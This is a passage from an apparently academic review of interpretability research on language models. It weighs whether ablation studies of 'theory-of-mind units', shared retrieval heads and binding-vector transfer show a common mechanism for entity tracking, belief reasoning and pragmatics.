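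When Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed the theory-of-mind units, performance fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics. However, most of this effect does not seem specific to those units. On the scale of their statistical model, theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25 compared with the intact models, but this was only 0.06 more than the drop after zeroing the control units. Pragmatics performance fell by 0.30, only 0.07 more than with the control units. They found no clear drop on general language tests, but could not show that the effect was larger on pragmatics than on those tests.

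In a follow-up on selected models, Tsvilodub and colleagues included Kim and Schuster's box task, which tests entity tracking. Zeroing the units found using stories about beliefs or economic games affected entity tracking about as much as it affected theory of mind and pragmatics. The effect on other tasks, including analogies, was less consistent. They suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on mechanisms for entity tracking.

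If zeroing some units makes a model worse at both box and belief tasks, both tasks depend on something those units affect. That could be a shared binding code, but it could also be general information about the text or a step in choosing the answer. Swapping codes gives stronger evidence because it should produce one particular wrong answer, which damage alone would be unlikely to produce consistently.

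Zeroing single entries is especially imprecise, because one entry can contribute to several unrelated subspaces and zeroing it may damage separate codes at once. The design also does not rule out a shared readout, because all the theory-of-mind and pragmatics tests use multiple-choice questions and the units could help the model choose among the options.

The method also targets something different from the divergence heads. One of its comparisons contrasts false beliefs with outdated photographs, so it favours units that respond differently to the two. Sahin and colleagues found that the model treats them in much the same way when it detects divergence. The two studies are therefore compatible if the model uses both general and more specialised components for belief stories.

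### What shared retrieval heads imply

Defenders of a common mechanism can reply that a head has to find the right word before copying it. In a lookback, the head does this by matching a pointer with an address, using query and key matrices that are the same in every task. If one head finds the right object in a box task and the right drink in a belief story, both tasks must supply pointers and addresses that these matrices can match. Common retrieval heads would then be evidence about the pointers and addresses as well as the final copying step.

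This is a good reason to take shared heads seriously, but it doesn't establish that the tasks share a common code. A head's query can hold more than one kind of information. In the box task, for example, the heads that Lee and colleagues examined matched both order and the object's identity. The same head could therefore use order in one task and a word's identity in another. The pointer subspaces also differ between CausalToM and BigToM, which is a reason not to assume a common code.

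Feng and Steinhardt's transfer of binding vectors between tasks is a better answer to the readout objection, that the tasks share only output heads. They edited the model's activations at the people and countries in the passage, well before the model copied or recalled an answer. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes restored the right pairs of people and countries, which a common set of output heads can't explain. This evidence covers only short lists of facts.

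For beliefs and multi-hop questions, researchers could separate binding from readout by changing only the form of the answer, for example by asking the same model "What is in Carla's cup?" and "Is there coffee in Carla's cup?" Both questions require the model to link the cup to its contents, but the first answer is a word from the story and the second is yes or no. Heads that matter for both questions, and also for questions about boxes, would be much better candidates for a common binding mechanism, particularly if switching them off did not affect how the model completes "The capital of France is".
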